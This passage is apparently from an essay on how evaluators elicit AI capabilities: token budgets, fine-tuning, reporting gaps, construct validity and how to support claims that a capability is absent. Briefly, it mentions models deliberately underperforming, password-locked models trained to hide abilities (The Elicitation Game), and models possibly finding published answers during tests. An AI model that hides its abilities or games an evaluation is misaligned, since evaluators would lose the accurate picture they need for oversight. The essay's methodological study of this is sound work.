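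On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At a steady rate, that is about five percentage points per doubling, so the model would score about 35% with 100 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 50 million would have no reason to call 30% the model's limit.

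AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other fields. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's budget from eight million to 32 million tokens hardly changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5. This is compatible with AISI's software results, because those gains came at smaller budgets.

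A low token cap also distorts comparisons between models. In AISI's and METR's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models would show their advantage. AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long with 50 million. The estimated rate of progress over the previous year was also about 60% higher at the larger budget. The elicitation gap can therefore widen as models improve if evaluators keep the same token budget.

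AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap for some comparisons, although it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Without it, the latest models solve too many of the tasks for anyone to calculate a time horizon. Using the cap is sensible for ranking models, but the results are poor evidence of what a model can't do.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because longer attempts begin to work, then rises because more of the money goes on attempts that are already hopeless. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but the model may be able to do harder tasks with a much larger one. If attempts costing $2 succeed 20% of the time and attempts costing $10 succeed 28% of the time, the cost per success rises from $10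 to about $36, but somebody who badly wants one of the harder tasks done may be glad to pay it.

### Training that may teach the skill

Further training, or fine-tuning, is usually the most demanding way to elicit a capability, since it requires suitable examples and access to the model's parameters. Its results are also the hardest to interpret. Suppose a model scores 20% on chemistry questions, and after training on 1,000 similar questions it scores 70%. The training may have taught it the chemistry, or only how to answer this kind of question using chemistry it had already learned. The same doubt arises when a child succeeds at a task after a lot of help from the experimenter.

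A fault unrelated to the skill being tested can cause a low score. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, gave a model extra training that improved nearly all its scores, but its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from about 47 to 25. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had not taught it to produce the marker that ends a text. When they repeated the training on the same data with that fault corrected, the score was 66.

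*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, tries to separate eliciting from teaching by limiting how much training can change a model. The researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold much new knowledge, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. However, the 50% figure comes from the best cases, and some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

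Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs in training. They start from the model's surprise at the right answer. If it gave that answer a probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 50% and about 0.01 bits for 99%. The excess description length (EDL) is a sum over all the training examples:

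EDL = Σ (surprise at each example before training on it − average surprise of the final model at new examples)

Suppose two models both answer yes-or-no questions with 50% accuracy before training and 99% accuracy after training on 1,000 examples. The first reaches 99% after two examples, so its EDL is about two bits. The second improves slowly, averaging half a bit of surprise per example over the 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 485 bits. The first model probably only needed to learn what the task was, while the second had much more to learn.

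*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several families of models and to tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases a few bits from a single example were enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

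The measure depends on the training method, so a clumsy method could make an existing ability look new. Needing few examples doesn't prove that the ability already existed, because Donoway and colleagues show that one example can sometimes remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule. A model may also have half a skill, in which case training partly elicits the skill and partly teaches it. As a check, evaluators could give the same training to a model they are confident lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill rather than eliciting it.

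Whether fine-tuning reveals dangerous knowledge or adds it matters more for some questions than for others. Somebody who wants to misuse a model doesn't care which it does. But Donoway and colleagues point out that an ability the model already has may take very little data and computation to bring out, so many more people could do it.

### Settings that papers leave out

Readers can judge how hard researchers tried to elicit a model's capabilities only if the paper describes the setup. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined how often papers do. They searched a database of academic work for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 results, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task, in a field such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result. An AI model extracted the details from the abstracts, and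 from the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a usable copy available. Two people independently coded a sample as a check.

These are the shares of full-text papers that reported each detail, counting only papers to which it applied:

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was switched on | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
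| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Some papers did not make clear which model they had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor classified 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the other 788 did not specify, at least in the abstract, which version of ChatGPT they meant. Studies in leading medical journals report the version more often. An earlier audit of 159 such studies, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 97% gave the model version but only 49% gave the exact prompt.

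They also compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median shortfall was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because most papers don't say when the test took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median shortfall was only 3.5 points.

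About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor may read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers had shown only that one small model failed without reasoning or tools. The audit doesn't show that such conclusions are wrong, since a newer model might have failed too. Papers with negative conclusions also didn't test significantly weaker models than papers with positive ones. The low figure for tools may overstate the problem, because researchers who gave a model no tools may not have thought to mention it.

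### Measuring the right thing

A paper can describe its setup fully and still test the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability that the test is meant to measure. Such an ability is called a construct, meaning that researchers can't measure it directly in the way they can measure height. Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity for psychological tests in 1955. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of the traditional checks to language models. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on mathematics tests correlated as strongly with reading scores as with each other, the mathematics tests might largely be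 measuring reading.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Of the papers, 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

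At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took some or all of their questions from whatever was easy to obtain. They give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score may not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

The review covered benchmarks published up to 2024, and its figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is too low for small differences between the percentages to be reliable, but it doesn't undermine the finding that few papers used statistical tests.

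Poor validity can raise or lower a score. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is meant to test reasoning but also requires reading and calculation. A model that reasons well may lose points through arithmetic errors, while one that has seen similar problems may do well without much reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

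As with Lara's questions, an average can hide a serious weakness. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which an overall score of 54% on a mathematics benchmark concealed scores from 27% to 74% on different topics.

Elicitation itself can make a score misleadingly high. If a model has a calculator, its score no longer shows whether it can do arithmetic unaided. Starace used GAIA questions whose answers are public, and the models could search the web, so some of their successes may have come from finding the published answers. METR guards against this by having an AI system scan every attempt for cheating and a person review the suspicious ones. Even a genuine best score measures maximum performance, and gives little indication of what the model will do for an ordinary user who types one short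 question.

### What a claim of absence needs

A developer's claim that its model can't break into a well-defended computer network needs support from enough attempts on the right kind of test. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred failures at 10 million tokens would have been almost no evidence about what those models could do with larger budgets. Long tasks are also expensive to create, so evaluators often have few of them. A commenter who seems to work for METR, replying to the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, agreed that METR had too few long tasks to measure the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 accurately.

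Elicitation has to be at least as good as anything the people of concern could manage. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so a test that would reassure us about a bored teenager may not reassure us about a criminal gang. Under its protocol, researchers run a pilot, fix obvious failures, try a wide range of prompts and report what didn't work. Some of the obvious failures come from the test rather than the model. METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. A model may also underperform deliberately. A best-practice document for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies, includes elicitation experiments as a step in an evaluation.

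A laboratory that finds no virus in a patient's sample needs to know that its test detects the virus when it is present. Evaluators who find no sign of an ability likewise need to try their methods on a system known to have it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions, but in a programming task only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant models. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. Success with these models is only a rough guide to how well the methods work on others, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that has never surfaced.

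A model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the same methods bring out that ability in more of the comparison systems that have it. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 50% chance of having the ability. A failure lowers that chance to 9% if the methods work on 90% of those comparison systems, but only to 41% if they work on 30%.

Finally, a claim that a model lacks a capability needs a stated margin, which "The model cannot hack networks" does not have. A better claim would be that the model solved none of 60 independent tasks, with specified tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and that the same methods succeeded with a comparison system. By the rule of three, the model's success rate on such tasks is then probably below 5%. Readers can decide whether that is low enough, and other evaluators know what they would have to do to disprove the claim.

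### Can anyone prove that an ability is absent?

A sceptic can answer that no list of precautions is enough, because evaluators could always try another prompt or use more resources. If elicitation includes unlimited training, almost any model could learn almost anything, and claims that a model lacks a capability would almost always be false.

This is a good argument against an unqualified claim that a model "cannot" do something, but not against a claim that states its limits, because success with a thousand times more computation would not contradict it. Harding and Sharadin rely on the same idea when they suggest that some practically available action must bring about the result. No one asks for strict proof of other negative findings, either. Demuth's recordings of Sesotho, for instance, could only put an upper limit on how often people use the missing construction.

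Evaluators can also examine how the score changes as they increase the budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, they have not found the limit. If it has stayed flat over several doublings, a larger budget for the same setup probably won't help much. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. But a flat curve is evidence only about the model and scaffold tested, and a better scaffold might make the score rise again.

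A limit that is reasonable today may not stay reasonable for long. As tokens become cheaper, a small group may be able to afford an attack that only a government could afford before, and new tools may bring out more from the same model. A claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore be dated and make some allowance for progress. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected its time-horizon measure six months ahead using aggressive assumptions. It judged that the risks it was considering would remain low if trends held, but said it could not rule out a sudden break. METR based this judgement partly on what OpenAI had told it about the model's expected capabilities and about elicitation.
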